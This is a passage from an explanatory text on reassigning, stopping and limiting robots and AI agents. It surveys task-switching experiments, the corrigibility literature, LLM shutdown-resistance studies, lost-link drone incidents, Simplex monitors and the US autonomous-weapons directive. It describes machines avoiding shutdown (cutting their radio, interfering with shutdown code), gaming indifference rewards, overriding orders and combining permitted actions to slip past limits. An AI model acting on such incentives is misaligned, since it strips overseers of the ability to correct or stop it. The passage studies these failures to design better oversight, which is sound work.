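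Success rose quickly over the first ten or so actions after the message and then levelled off. When the message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 had succeeded in about 50 percent of tasks after ten actions and 55 percent after 30. The weakest of the six models, Mistral Large 3, reached about 23 percent after 30. All six models date from 2025, so the rates are weak evidence of how newer ones would perform. The shape of the curve is more useful, because it suggests that an agent that hasn't completed the revised task fairly soon is unlikely to do so if left to continue. DM0.5, by contrast, often reached the new goal late because it was still working on the old one.

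Zou and colleagues also ran the agents without the interrupting message and judged them by the revised request. The agents almost never met a revised requirement, but they did much better when the revision retracted one. An agent that never receives the message "it needn't be blue" may still find an acceptable item. As with the half-closed drawer, an acceptable result alone doesn't prove that the message had any effect.

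In one failed run, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user gave a new starting point. The old starting point stayed in the map's "From" field, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. A physical robot can make the same mistake if its navigation software still holds the old destination.

A supervisor may also want the old task back later, as with pumps 10 to 14. *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this in simulated buildings, where an agent has a list of places to find. When a more urgent list arrives, the agent finishes its current search, works through the new list, and then returns to the next unfinished item on the old one. The tests included runs with one interruption, two in succession, and one interruption within another.

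A robot can do well overall and still have trouble resuming its old task. In one set of runs with a single interruption, the researchers' method reached 51.7 percent of all targets and an earlier method, MTU3D, reached 49.6 percent. But on the first target after the old list resumed, the researchers' method succeeded in 49.0 percent of cases and MTU3D in 56.1 percent. Resuming a second time was harder than the first in two of the three data sets and easier in the third.

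These tests leave out much of what makes resuming difficult. The software repeated the next instruction when the old list resumed, so the agent did not have to remember it. The agent also never had to switch in the middle of a search. Waiting for a natural break doesn't solve the problem for an arm, though it seems sensible when the new task isn't urgent. Most switches made after the first task was complete still failed in the *Causeway* experiments, as did most of π0's in the simulated tests by Li and colleagues. The arm may also need to return to a normal starting posture.

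### From simulated tabletops to working robots

A simulator can restore a moment exactly and continue it under two different instructions, which nobody can do with a real robot arm and real objects. Pakdamansavoji reran simulated tasks 293 times without any change, and 283 reruns were bit-for-bit identical. Without this kind of comparison, the researchers could not have found that 37 of 40 apparent successes in DTU-Bench would have happened anyway.

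These success rates can't be assumed to hold for robots at work, because none of the experiments measured a commercial robot in daily use. The tested models were research releases that had learned a small set of tabletop tasks with objects in nearly the same places each time, which may have led them to rely on the camera image. A commercial robot may do better if it learned from more varied recordings, or if ordinary software above the model can cancel a task and park the arm. It may also do worse, because its orders arrive late, its cameras get dirty, and people word their instructions badly.

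Simulated tests also cannot show how much harm a failed switch does. A simulator can register that an object fell, but not that it broke, hit someone's foot or contaminated a water tank. It also provides exact data on whether the robot has met its goal, whereas a real robot must rely on a sensor, which may be wrong.

Real arms failed in the *Causeway* experiments and in the tests by Chen and colleagues and Li and colleagues, so the failure is not an artefact of simulation. A buyer should therefore expect the same kinds of failure and measure how often they occur on her own robot and tasks.

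### An acceptance check for a new task

The experiments suggest five checks before a supervisor treats a reassignment as complete. Nobody has tested them together as a procedure.

| Check | In the valve house | Error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| The robot acknowledges the change | It names the rod as the new target and the lamp as cancelled | The order did not arrive, or the robot added the new task to the old one |
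| Its first action fits the new task | The hand moves away from the lamp and towards the rod | The robot has the right words but follows the scene |
| It abandons the old task | The lamp stays on the shelf | The robot finishes the old task first |
| The new result lasts | The rod stays in the gripper until the next order | The robot met the goal only in passing |
| It leaves nothing harmful behind | Nothing has fallen, and no valve, door or lift is waiting for the robot | The robot dropped an object or left a job half done |

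The first action is the earliest physical evidence, but its value depends on how different the two tasks look. Suppose half of all new orders take effect, and a robot that has taken up the new task always makes the right first move. If a robot still following the old task makes the same move half the time by coincidence, seeing it raises the probability that the order took effect from one half to

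0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3

If the coincidence happens only one time in 20, the probability rises to about 95 percent. The supervisor therefore learns very little from a reach towards the shelf when the lamp and the rod lie side by side. She can have the robot back its arm away first, which makes the check more informative and the robot more likely to obey.

The software could warn her even earlier, before it sends the order. It could have the model generate its next movements under the old and new instructions, as the method in *DeRail* does, and compare them. If they are nearly the same, the screen could show "Order unlikely to take effect from here. Move arm back first?"

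The third check has to last at least as long as the robot would have needed to finish the old task. If lifting the lamp takes 20 seconds, seeing it still on the shelf after five seconds is weak evidence that the robot has dropped the task. The fourth check needs a similar margin, because in the drawer tasks ten good observations in a row were usually followed by failure. If the robot is closing or filling something or moving through a doorway, the supervisor should look again after the movement would have ended.

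The last check should compare the scene with both the new goal and how it was before the old task began. The check includes anything the robot put down or opened in the valve house on its way to the lamp, and any unfinished work elsewhere. When the robot returns to pump ten, it should pass the same five checks again, with the leak search as the old task.

A supervisor with four robots can't watch every arm for 20 seconds after each order, so software should do most of the checking. It should use evidence that doesn't come from the model it is checking, such as a fixed camera on the shelf or a force sensor in the gripper. The robot's own status line showed "picking up listening rod" throughout. If the camera shows the hand closing on the lamp, the software can hold the arm and alert the supervisor while the lamp is still on the shelf.

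## Giving the machine a reason to accept correction

The arm in the valve house gained nothing by lifting the lamp. It continued the old task because its model relied too heavily on the camera image, and better training can reduce that kind of failure. But a machine that can switch tasks may still not do so, because its software compares possible plans and gives the highest score to one in which nobody interrupts it. A more capable planner makes this problem worse because it finds more ways to avoid the interruption.

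The two problems should look different in tests. An arm that cannot switch fails after the order arrives, while a planner with an incentive to avoid correction may act before anyone sends an order, for example by choosing a route through a tunnel without radio coverage. The failed switches in the robot-arm experiments can all be explained without such an incentive.

### What a fixed goal rewards

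Suppose the waterworks robot's planner scores one point for each pump inspected. The robot has inspected nine of 14 pumps, and there is a probability *q* that the supervisor will now end the inspection. The expected score is 14 − 5*q*. If the planner could switch off the robot's radio so that the order to stop never arrived, the score would be 14. Switching it off is the better plan whenever *q* is above zero, and at *q* = 0.2 it is worth giving up as much as one pump inspection to do so.

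*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) argues that a machine with almost any fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off or given a new goal, because either would stop its progress towards the current one. If a robot is scored on the pumps it inspects, for example, reassigning it to look for leaks would lower its score. Evidence that its programmers intended another goal wouldn't change this, because the score doesn't include their intentions.

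Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction despite this incentive. It must tolerate or assist attempts to change it or turn it off, and must not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and any subsystem it creates must be equally open to correction. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe corrigibility as following an overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing her.

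The incentive matters only if the planner can act on it. Soares and colleagues point out that programmers can easily make a simple machine shut down at the press of a button. This becomes harder when the machine can consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or manipulating the people who might press it. The waterworks robot's planner has no "radio off" action, so the robot stops when told. If a large language model chose the robot's actions, the options would be much harder to list.

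Experiments in 2025 and 2026, including Schlatter and colleagues' *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026), found that some language models sometimes interfered with their own shutdown, at rates that varied with the model and the wording of its instructions. The cause is disputed. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* attributes the resistance it studied to unclear priorities, because the resistance disappeared when the instructions gave shutdown priority. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) stresses that researchers designed such tests to provoke the behaviour and that the results do not demonstrate a survival drive.

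The evidence about robots is more limited. Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a demonstration with one robot dog, which cannot show how often a working robot would resist. The result also may not apply to vision-language-action models or to robots with a stop circuit that the model cannot affect.

### Paying the machine to stop

One possible remedy is to award the robot points for shutting down on command. If it expects 14 points for finishing its task and 5 for shutting down, it scores more by preventing the shutdown order. If shutting down earns 20, its best plan is to get the supervisor to press the shutdown button, perhaps by driving at someone. Soares and colleagues prove that the reward can be too low or too high.

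A technique called utility indifference gives a machine whose shutdown button is pressed exactly the reward it would have expected without the press. The machine then has no reason to give anything up to prevent or cause a press, but it also has no reason to keep the button working. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that writes the control software for heavy construction equipment. It would not accept even a tiny delay to make that equipment obey a shutdown order.

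Indifference can also reward cheating. Suppose the machine scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the machine's shutdown button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The machine receives the same amount as compensation when the arm presses the button, so building the arm raises its expected score to 10 without improving anything.

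Soares and colleagues also reject penalties for deception or for blocking the button, because the machine would still gain by finding a harmful method that the penalty doesn't cover. They want a design that never searches for such methods.

They set five requirements for a solution. The machine should shut down when someone presses the button, have no incentive to prevent the press, have no incentive to cause it, build only machines that also obey shutdown orders, and otherwise do its normal job. None of the designs they examined met all five. Nayebi (2026) still uses this list to define corrigibility.

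### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. The robot treats her decision to switch it off as evidence of what is best.

At the waterworks, suppose the robot has found the leak and could close a valve. If the valve feeds only the leaking pipe, closing it is worth +10. If it also supplies a hospital, closing it is worth −20. The robot's software gives the first case a probability of 0.8. The robot can close the valve without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the supervisor decide whether to switch it off. If she is perfectly informed, the expected values are:

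- Close the valve: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4
- Switch off: 0
- Defer to her: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Deferring gains 4 points over acting because she prevents the one case in which the robot would cut off the hospital. The general rule compares two averages. If *U* is the uncertain value of the action and *E* means the average over the possibilities, then

*E*[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(*E*[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of deferring to someone who always chooses correctly, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. The left side is larger whenever the action might turn out either good or bad, so the robot gains by leaving the switch working and needs no bonus for being switched off.

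Real supervisors make mistakes. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whichever kind of valve it is. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.2 × (−20) × *e* = 8 − 12*e*

Deferring is worth more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. Above that, the robot scores more by closing the valve without asking. If she decides by tossing a coin, deferring is worth 2. Her decision then carries no information about the valve, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare such a random shutdown to a lightning strike.

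The robot has a reason to bypass its supervisor only if she sometimes stops good actions. If her only mistake were approving bad actions, deferring to her would be worth 8 − 4*e*, which never falls below 4. Even a supervisor who approves everything gives the robot no reason to avoid her, though she doesn't protect the hospital either.

A constant error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' model, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the supervisor wrongly stopped 27 percent of good closures but wrongly approved only 12 percent of bad ones, deferring would be worth about 5.4, still more than acting.

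The robot's confidence matters as much as her accuracy. The table keeps the same payoffs and a constant error rate.

| Robot's probability that closing is right | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect supervisor | Deferring is better if she errs in fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 33% of cases |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% of cases |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% of cases |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never better |

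If a robot is certain its action is right, it calculates no benefit from deferring to its supervisor, and a loss if the supervisor might wrongly stop it. But it could be certain and still be wrong, for example if it fully trusted a false reading like the Cruise taxi's "side impact".

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that if people's judgement is limited, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty alone isn't enough, because the robot in the example is uncertain at a probability of 0.8 and would still bypass a supervisor who errs in 40 percent of cases.

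Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers should not make it as uncertain as possible. When it was too uncertain, it chose badly, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes setting the right level of uncertainty as a fine balance.

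Soares and colleagues had already raised the deeper objection that uncertainty about the goal does not help if the programmers made a mistake in the rule for learning it. They imagine a system whose rule is to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist being turned off while it drugged people.

The off-switch game avoids this problem partly by assuming that the supervisor's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she values. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself. That seems a serious gap, since a working robot also has cameras, sensors and records of earlier jobs.

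### Learning from interruptions

A robot that learns by trial and error can develop an incentive that nobody programmed. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone has to switch the robot off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. Ignoring the time it takes to go outside, the average reward for fetching a box falls to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner still considers the boxes outside more important.

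Orseau and Armstrong want the robot to learn as if nobody will interrupt it again, a property they call safe interruptibility. The first step is to treat an interruption as temporarily replacing the robot's action, so its software should record "halt" rather than "carried a box and earned nothing".

The result then depends on how the robot learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, estimate the future reward from each action. After each step, they correct the estimate using the reward just received and the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best next action, while Sarsa uses the one the robot takes.

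Once the robot is outside, its best action is to carry a box, which is worth 1. Q-learning therefore values going outside at 1, however often people halt the robot there. Sarsa includes the halts, which are worth 0, and values going outside at 0.5. Both figures leave out later rewards and their discounting. Orseau and Armstrong's modified version, Safe Sarsa, replaces the forced halt in its update with an action that the robot's own policy might have chosen.

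The proof for Q-learning applies only in the limit of endless learning. The robot must keep trying every action in every situation and be able to get from any situation to any other. A robot that falls down a shaft and cannot get out does not meet the second condition.

The proof also requires the robot to ignore some interruptions while it learns, because a stop that always works in one place could prevent it from discovering what it can do there. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the chance that the robot ignores a stop order at step *t* is 1/log *t*, which is still about 7 percent at step one million. Designers can make this chance smaller, but not zero. Ignoring some stop orders may be acceptable in a simulator, but an emergency stop on a physical robot has to work every time, even if the robot learns less well.

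A robot that learns as if interruptions will never happen also has no reason to prepare for them, so it may pause in the door of the goods lift as readily as anywhere else. Orseau and Armstrong give the example of a robot that people interrupt at 2 a.m. every night, which should put its work in order beforehand. They suggest that getting a robot to prepare in this way may need a completely different solution. It is unclear whether every learning method can be made safely interruptible as easily as Sarsa.

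### When the order is wrong

A corrigible robot could still do harm by carrying out a mistaken order. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that infers what a person values from her orders, then chooses the action that seems best by that estimate. The paper proves that if she sometimes gives the wrong order, the best robot of this kind does more for her than one that always obeys, an advantage that comes entirely from disobedience. For example, if the supervisor has just discussed a leak in the east valve house and then types "west", going east may serve her better.

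But the proof assumes that the robot's model includes everything the supervisor cares about. In simulations with randomly generated preferences, a robot whose model left out relevant factors disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant extra factors was more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed. Suppose the supervisor orders the waterworks robot to take a longer route because there is chlorine gas in the short one. If the robot's model includes only distance and battery charge, her order looks like a mistake.

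Milli and colleagues suggest a test for such gaps. The robot obeys its first ten orders, regardless of its own estimate. For each order, the software checks whether the robot would have obeyed after learning from that order alone. If the robot would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should err on the side of obedience. The simulations support the direction of these effects, but they cannot measure how often a real supervisor is wrong.

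In *Sorry, I Can't Do That*, Briggs and Scheutz consider orders that a robot should refuse, and they built a mechanism that lets a robot reject an instruction and explain why. IEEE Spectrum reports in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans* that their robot ignored orders that would lead it to harm itself. In a later paper, *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue that robots must also be able to reject orders that could harm people.

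Their case is strongest when refusing an order leaves the machine safely stopped. In Austin, rejecting the mistaken answer would only have made the taxi wait longer behind the stop arms. But a robot allowed to reject any order it classes as harmful may also reject an order to stop. The off-switch game shows how this could happen if the robot is too confident or its supervisor often stops it by mistake.

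### Objecting without defeating a stop

The dispute is easier to settle if the robot's right to object does not include a right to continue. It may question an order, pause before starting something dangerous, or decline to start. When the supervisor tells it to stop, it should stop first and object afterwards. Chin recommends that shutdown not depend on the machine's own reasoning about whether to shut down.

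An objection can provide some of the benefit that Milli and colleagues find in disobedience, while leaving the supervisor in control. Suppose she would make the wrong decision about the valve in 40 percent of cases. Deferring to her is then worth 3.2, which is less than closing the valve without asking. If the robot first shows her which pipes the valve feeds, and this cuts her error rate to 20 percent, deferring is worth 5.6.

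A robot's objection to being stopped has to inform the supervisor without pressuring her. A robot that exaggerated the damage from a stop would influence her inappropriately, in Carey and Everitt's sense. Designers could restrict the robot to stating the proposed action, the evidence for it, and the expected effect of stopping. Even then, a sensor error can make an objection misleading without any exaggeration.

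Some people should not have a stop button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where offering the child an off switch would be irresponsible. The operator can decide beforehand who may stop the car, so that the car doesn't have to judge whether each authorised press is sensible.

Soares and colleagues also ask whether a machine constructing a building should stop all its heavy equipment immediately if that would endanger people nearby. A machine that lowers a load first is still obeying if the supervisor knows about the procedure and the machine cannot use it to finish its old task.

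Refusing to start can also do harm. Suppose the waterworks robot has stopped with a wheel on someone's foot, and its rear sensor wrongly reports a wall. The supervisor tells it to reverse, and it refuses. It should instead show her the sensor reading and, if she repeats the order, reverse slowly enough for her to stop it again.

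## Setting limits before the machine is sent out

A supervisor can't order a robot to stop while it is out of contact. The waterworks supervisor wants to send her robot through a service tunnel to a reservoir 600 metres away, and the concrete will block its radio almost as soon as it goes in. At 2 metres per second, it will be out of contact for five minutes each way. If it changes its own task in the tunnel, she can't question it, pause it or reassign it. The only limits that still apply will be those she set before it left and those built into the robot and the tunnel.

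### What each limit depends on

| Limit | At the waterworks | What enforces it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The tunnel and the reservoir building | Software that compares the robot's position with a map, or a locked gate | The position is wrong, or the robot brakes too late |
| Duration | Back within 40 minutes | A clock that ends the task | Time runs out where the robot cannot safely stop |
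| Actions | Drive, photograph and take readings, but turn no valves | A list of permitted commands, checked outside the planning software | Permitted actions add up to a forbidden one |
| Speed and force | 1 metre per second near people, and a weak grip | The motor controllers | Each motor stays within its limit but the hand does not |
| Fresh approval | Ask before entering an occupied room | A lock on the next step until an answer arrives | The robot does not notice that the room is occupied |

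An area limit in software needs a margin. Suppose the robot moves at 2 metres per second, its position estimate may be wrong by 1 metre, its software takes half a second to react, and it needs 2 metres to brake. It travels 1 metre before it reacts, so the margin has to be 4 metres. In the tunnel it has no satellite signal, so it estimates its position by counting wheel turns. An error of 1 percent grows to 6 metres by the far end, which increases the margin to 9 metres. A locked gate works without a position estimate, but it also stops people who need to get out.

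A time limit is easier to trust than a boundary on a map, but it can expire wherever the robot happens to be. If a 40-minute limit expires while the robot is in the tunnel, the robot stops there and blocks it. The supervisor could instead forbid new work after 30 minutes and leave the last ten for the return trip. The timer also has to keep running through a restart. Otherwise, a robot that reboots in the reservoir building gets another 40 minutes.

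The robot can combine permitted actions to do something that isn't on the permitted list. If it is allowed to drive and extend its probe, it can push a valve handle with the probe and turn it without ever using a "turn valve" command. Removing the gripper and probe would prevent this more reliably, but the robot then couldn't take readings.

Separate speed limits on the base and the arm can also fail to limit the hand's total speed. If the base rolls forward at 1 metre per second while the arm swings forward at 1.5, the hand approaches a person at 2.5. A force limit on the arm does not account for what the hand is holding, and the same push is much more dangerous with a screwdriver than with a flat palm.

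A rule that requires the robot to get fresh approval under certain conditions works only if a sensor can recognise the condition and a person can answer. The robot may be unable to reach anyone from inside a tunnel, for example, so the rule needs a default, such as skipping an occupied room and carrying on. Some conditions should also cover changes to the robot itself. If it has new software or a new tool since the supervisor last approved the trip, it should not leave until the supervisor approves the trip again.

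All these limits are weaker if the software that plans the robot's actions can also change them. For example, a planner that can edit the map of permitted areas can expand where the robot is allowed to go. Designers should therefore put the limits in a separate controller, where the planner can read them but not change them.

### Permission that runs out

If the robot usually has a radio link, the supervisor can give it permission to move that expires unless renewed. Her console sends a renewal every second, and each one allows the robot to act for, say, five more seconds. If the renewals stop, so does the robot, whether the radio broke, the console crashed or she chose to stop sending them. This works even when an ordinary stop order can't reach the robot.

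At 2 metres per second, the robot covers 10 metres in the five seconds after its last renewal. With 2 metres of braking, it stops at most 12 metres from where it received that renewal, provided the brakes act as soon as the permission expires. If the network delayed the renewal by three seconds and the robot counted the five seconds from when it arrived, the robot could travel 18 metres after the console sent it. The robot should count from the time of sending, which requires its clock to agree with the console's.

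A shorter expiry reduces the distance but causes more needless stops. Suppose the link loses each renewal with the same probability, independently of the others. With a five-second expiry, the robot stops only after five losses in a row, counting a renewal that arrives at the last moment as in time. If *p* is the chance of losing one renewal and *n* is the number of losses that stops the robot, the number of stops per hour is roughly

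3,600 × (1 − *p*) × *p*ⁿ

because a string of losses can begin after any renewal that got through.

| Expiry | Greatest distance after the last renewal | Stops per hour, 10% lost | Stops per hour, 30% lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4 m | 324 | 756 |
| 2 s | 6 m | 32 | 227 |
| 5 s | 12 m | 0.03 | 6 |
| 10 s | 22 m | Almost none | 0.01 |

On the better link, a two-second expiry stops the robot about every two minutes, while a five-second one stops it about once in 31 hours. On the worse link, even a five-second expiry stops it every ten minutes. A supervisor faced with such frequent stops will probably lengthen the expiry or disable it.

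In practice, renewals tend to be lost several in a row, for example when the robot rolls behind a steel tank. A 20-second gap stops the robot under every setting in the table, leaving it behind the tank, where no renewal can reach it. Designers could let it back up slowly to the last place where it had a good signal.

Slowing the robot down is often better than shortening the expiry. At half a metre per second, it could have a 20-second expiry and still stop within about 10 metres, and it would keep going through many more gaps. For the tunnel, though, the permission would have to last at least five minutes, which makes it effectively a duration limit, because the robot can drive the whole 600 metres in that time.

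If the console sends renewals automatically, they show only that the console is running, and the supervisor may be away. Requiring her to press a button every few seconds would be too burdensome with four robots. A reasonable compromise might be to use automatic renewals for driving and require a new confirmation from her for anything more dangerous.

### When the link is gone

A machine that has lost its link can hold its position, return to base, land (if it flies) or continue with its task, and any of these can be the wrong choice.

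Holding position suits a short interruption. It is wrong for a quadcopter with little charge left, a robot standing in a fire door, or any machine in a spot that never has a signal. Returning is wrong if something now blocks the way back, if the charge won't last, or if the route crosses a place the machine must not enter. A robot should also not bring a leaking chlorine bottle back to a dock beside the control room. Landing ends the flight quickly but is dangerous over a motorway or a crowd.

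Continuing the task after losing the link can be the most predictable choice, because people who know a drone's route can keep clear of it until it lands. Continuing is wrong when the next step needs approval or when the reason for the task may have changed. The inspection robot can finish photographing the reservoir without a link, but it should not then open a valve on instructions that are an hour old.

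A robot can also combine these choices. The waterworks robot might wait for 30 seconds, back up to the last place with a signal, and return to the tunnel entrance if it has received nothing for ten minutes. The supervisor should know this sequence, because during the outage it is her only way to work out where the robot is. When the link comes back, the robot should report its position and task before carrying out any orders that queued during the outage.

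A lost-link plan can also depend on a condition that no longer holds. At Nogales, the crew cut the transmission so that their Predator B would follow its programmed route, but the engine had stopped, and the route required a running engine.

### Two drones that did not come back as planned

On 2 August 2010, a US Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, a helicopter drone, lost its link to its operators during a test flight from Webster Field in southern Maryland. It was programmed to return if this happened, but according to the Navy's account at the time, it flew about 23 miles north and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. The operators regained control from another ground station after about half an hour and brought it back safely.

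The Navy blamed a software fault that kept the drone from following its lost-link procedure. Such a fallback runs only after something else has failed, so a fault in it can go unnoticed through many normal flights. The drone also needed an area limit independent of that procedure, such as a separate unit that tracked its position and could make it land before it crossed the boundary. A second control station helped, but only because the drone could still receive its signals.

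The US Air Force used a rougher solution on 13 September 2009 with an MQ-9 Reaper, a larger armed drone. It announced that operators had lost control of the Reaper during a combat mission over Afghanistan. When the drone was about to leave Afghan airspace, a crewed Air Force aircraft shot it down over a remote area in the north. The drone hit a mountainside, and the Air Force reported no civilian injuries.

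The missile enforced an area limit after the drone's own systems had failed to. This worked because another aircraft could reach the drone in time and the ground below was almost empty. Over a city, shooting it down might have done more harm than letting it cross the border. The Air Force's announcement did not explain why the drone's lost-link programming had not kept it inside the country.

### A simple controller in reserve

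Engineers can often prove that a simple braking routine will stop a robot in time, but not that a large neural network will always steer it well. Run-time assurance lets the robot use the network anyway, as long as a simpler routine can take over. Its best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s.

Simplex has four parts. An unverified controller, such as a vision-language-action model, normally drives the machine. A simpler controller, which engineers have verified, can bring the machine to a safe state. A monitor checks whether the machine's position and speed are within the region from which the simpler controller can still do this. A switching rule gives the simpler controller control before the machine leaves that region.

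The monitor must switch before the machine reaches the boundary, because the machine needs room to stop. Suppose the robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards the edge of a loading platform, and the monitor checks it every tenth of a second. The monitor must allow for the worst the network could do before the next check, which is to accelerate. If the robot accelerates and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it could cover 0.205 metres between checks and reach 2.1 metres per second, from which it would need another 2.205 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch if the edge is within 2.41 metres at a check. If it checked only once a second, that distance would be 7 metres, which would keep the robot away from most of a small platform.

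The robot also needs a rule for when to return control to the network. If the network takes over again as soon as the robot has slowed down, it may drive toward the edge again, and control will pass back and forth every few seconds. The software should wait until the robot is well clear of the edge, or until the supervisor has looked at what happened.

The monitor protects against a bad controller only to the extent that its own information is right. Suppose the floor is wet and the brakes slow the robot half as fast as the engineers assumed. Stopping then takes up to 4.6 metres, and a switch at 2.41 metres sends the robot over the edge. A position error of a few metres has the same effect, and it will probably affect both controllers if they share a sensor. The monitor also cannot react to a hazard it cannot measure, such as a person lying behind a crate.

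A Simplex monitor also cannot detect a wrong task carried out safely. The arm that lifted the lamp instead of the listening rod never came near a dangerous speed or a forbidden area, so the monitor would have let it finish. The architecture also needs a simple controller that works. If a humanoid has lost its balance software, the monitor may detect the problem in time but have no working controller to switch to.

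### The US rules for autonomous weapons

An expired or misunderstood permission is most dangerous when the machine is armed. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive, first issued in 2012, covers only armed machines, so it does not apply to an unarmed surveillance drone.

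The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires testing, training and doctrine to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a time, an area and other constraints consistent with what its commander and operator intend. If the weapon can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. The 2012 version limited only the time. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted that version, concludes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography.

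A weapon can check its position and the time against set limits, but it cannot measure its commander's intention, so somebody has to turn an order such as "defend this convoy until it reaches the bridge" into coordinates and minutes. The directive gives no figures for either. If the convoy stops early, the weapon may stay within its limits while doing something its commander no longer wants. Without a communications link, it cannot get further input, so the only option left is to end the engagement.

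The rule limits the weapon's use of force but not where it flies. A drone like the Reaper of 2009 could therefore drift towards a border without breaking the rule, as long as it attacked nothing.

The directive also restricts reassignment. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon that has passed this review needs a new one if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. Scharre calls this added requirement particularly consequential. A weapon approved for intercepting missiles at sea would probably need a new review before anyone used it against vehicles on land, and its operator could not make that change on her own. How far the requirement limits reassignment depends largely on what counts as a substantial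 change.

Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised ones that defend bases or vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. Under the 2012 rules, Scharre explains, such a weapon had to be in the same place as people who could shut it down by hand. The 2023 text dropped that condition, so the supervisor may now be far away and depend on a communications link to shut the weapon down.

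The directive's definitions may make up for some of this. A supervised weapon must let operators stop an engagement before it does unacceptable damage, even if the weapon fails, and the Department of Defense lists degraded communications among the causes of failure. Together, they seem to call for a second channel or a weapon that stops by itself when the link drops, though the directive does not explicitly require either.

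### Criticism and defence of the directive

Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group that campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, welcomed the new area limit but called the directive as a whole inadequate. It objects that the directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" without explaining what is appropriate or who decides. It also considers the new phrase "sufficient confidence" weaker than the earlier duty to "ensure" that weapons work as intended. Scharre agrees that the new wording is softer.

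The group also criticises the removal of a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. A Pentagon official replied that the drafters had cut "control" for technical accuracy, because people kept asking what it meant and how it differed from judgment. That is a fair question, but people could also ask what "appropriate levels" means. Other parts of the directive still require protection against unauthorised interference, so the deletion matters less than it seems to on its own.

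The objection about waivers is stronger. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The basic requirement to limit time and area appears elsewhere in the directive and seems to still apply after a waiver, but the three officials would no longer have to check that the weapon meets it. Human Rights Watch adds that outsiders cannot tell how the review works in practice. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson reportedly said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review, and in 2023 an official declined to comment on individual weapons.

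Defenders of the revision see it mainly as a way to make the existing process work. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, described the changes as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. Scharre told the same outlet that the old text required a review without explaining how to start one. The new text names an office to receive requests, sets up a working group, and requires officials to record why an exempt weapon is exempt. These changes make it harder for a weapon to skip the review by accident, but the public has no way to check the result.

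A participant in the revision gives a more basic defence in War on the Rocks, arguing that weapons that can work without an operator are more necessary because the war in Ukraine showed that electronic warfare can disrupt remotely piloted ones. The argument is plausible, but it means that armies will want autonomy most in places where nobody can call the weapon back, so limits on time and area matter more there than a right to intervene.

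Human Rights Watch wants to ban weapons that select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and autonomous weapons that target people. The directive prohibits neither outright. A ban would remove the risk of a badly set limit for those weapons. The directive allows some risk, stating that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

### The update ordered in June 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09. It gave the Secretary of War (the administration's current title for the defence secretary) 90 days, which ended on 3 September.

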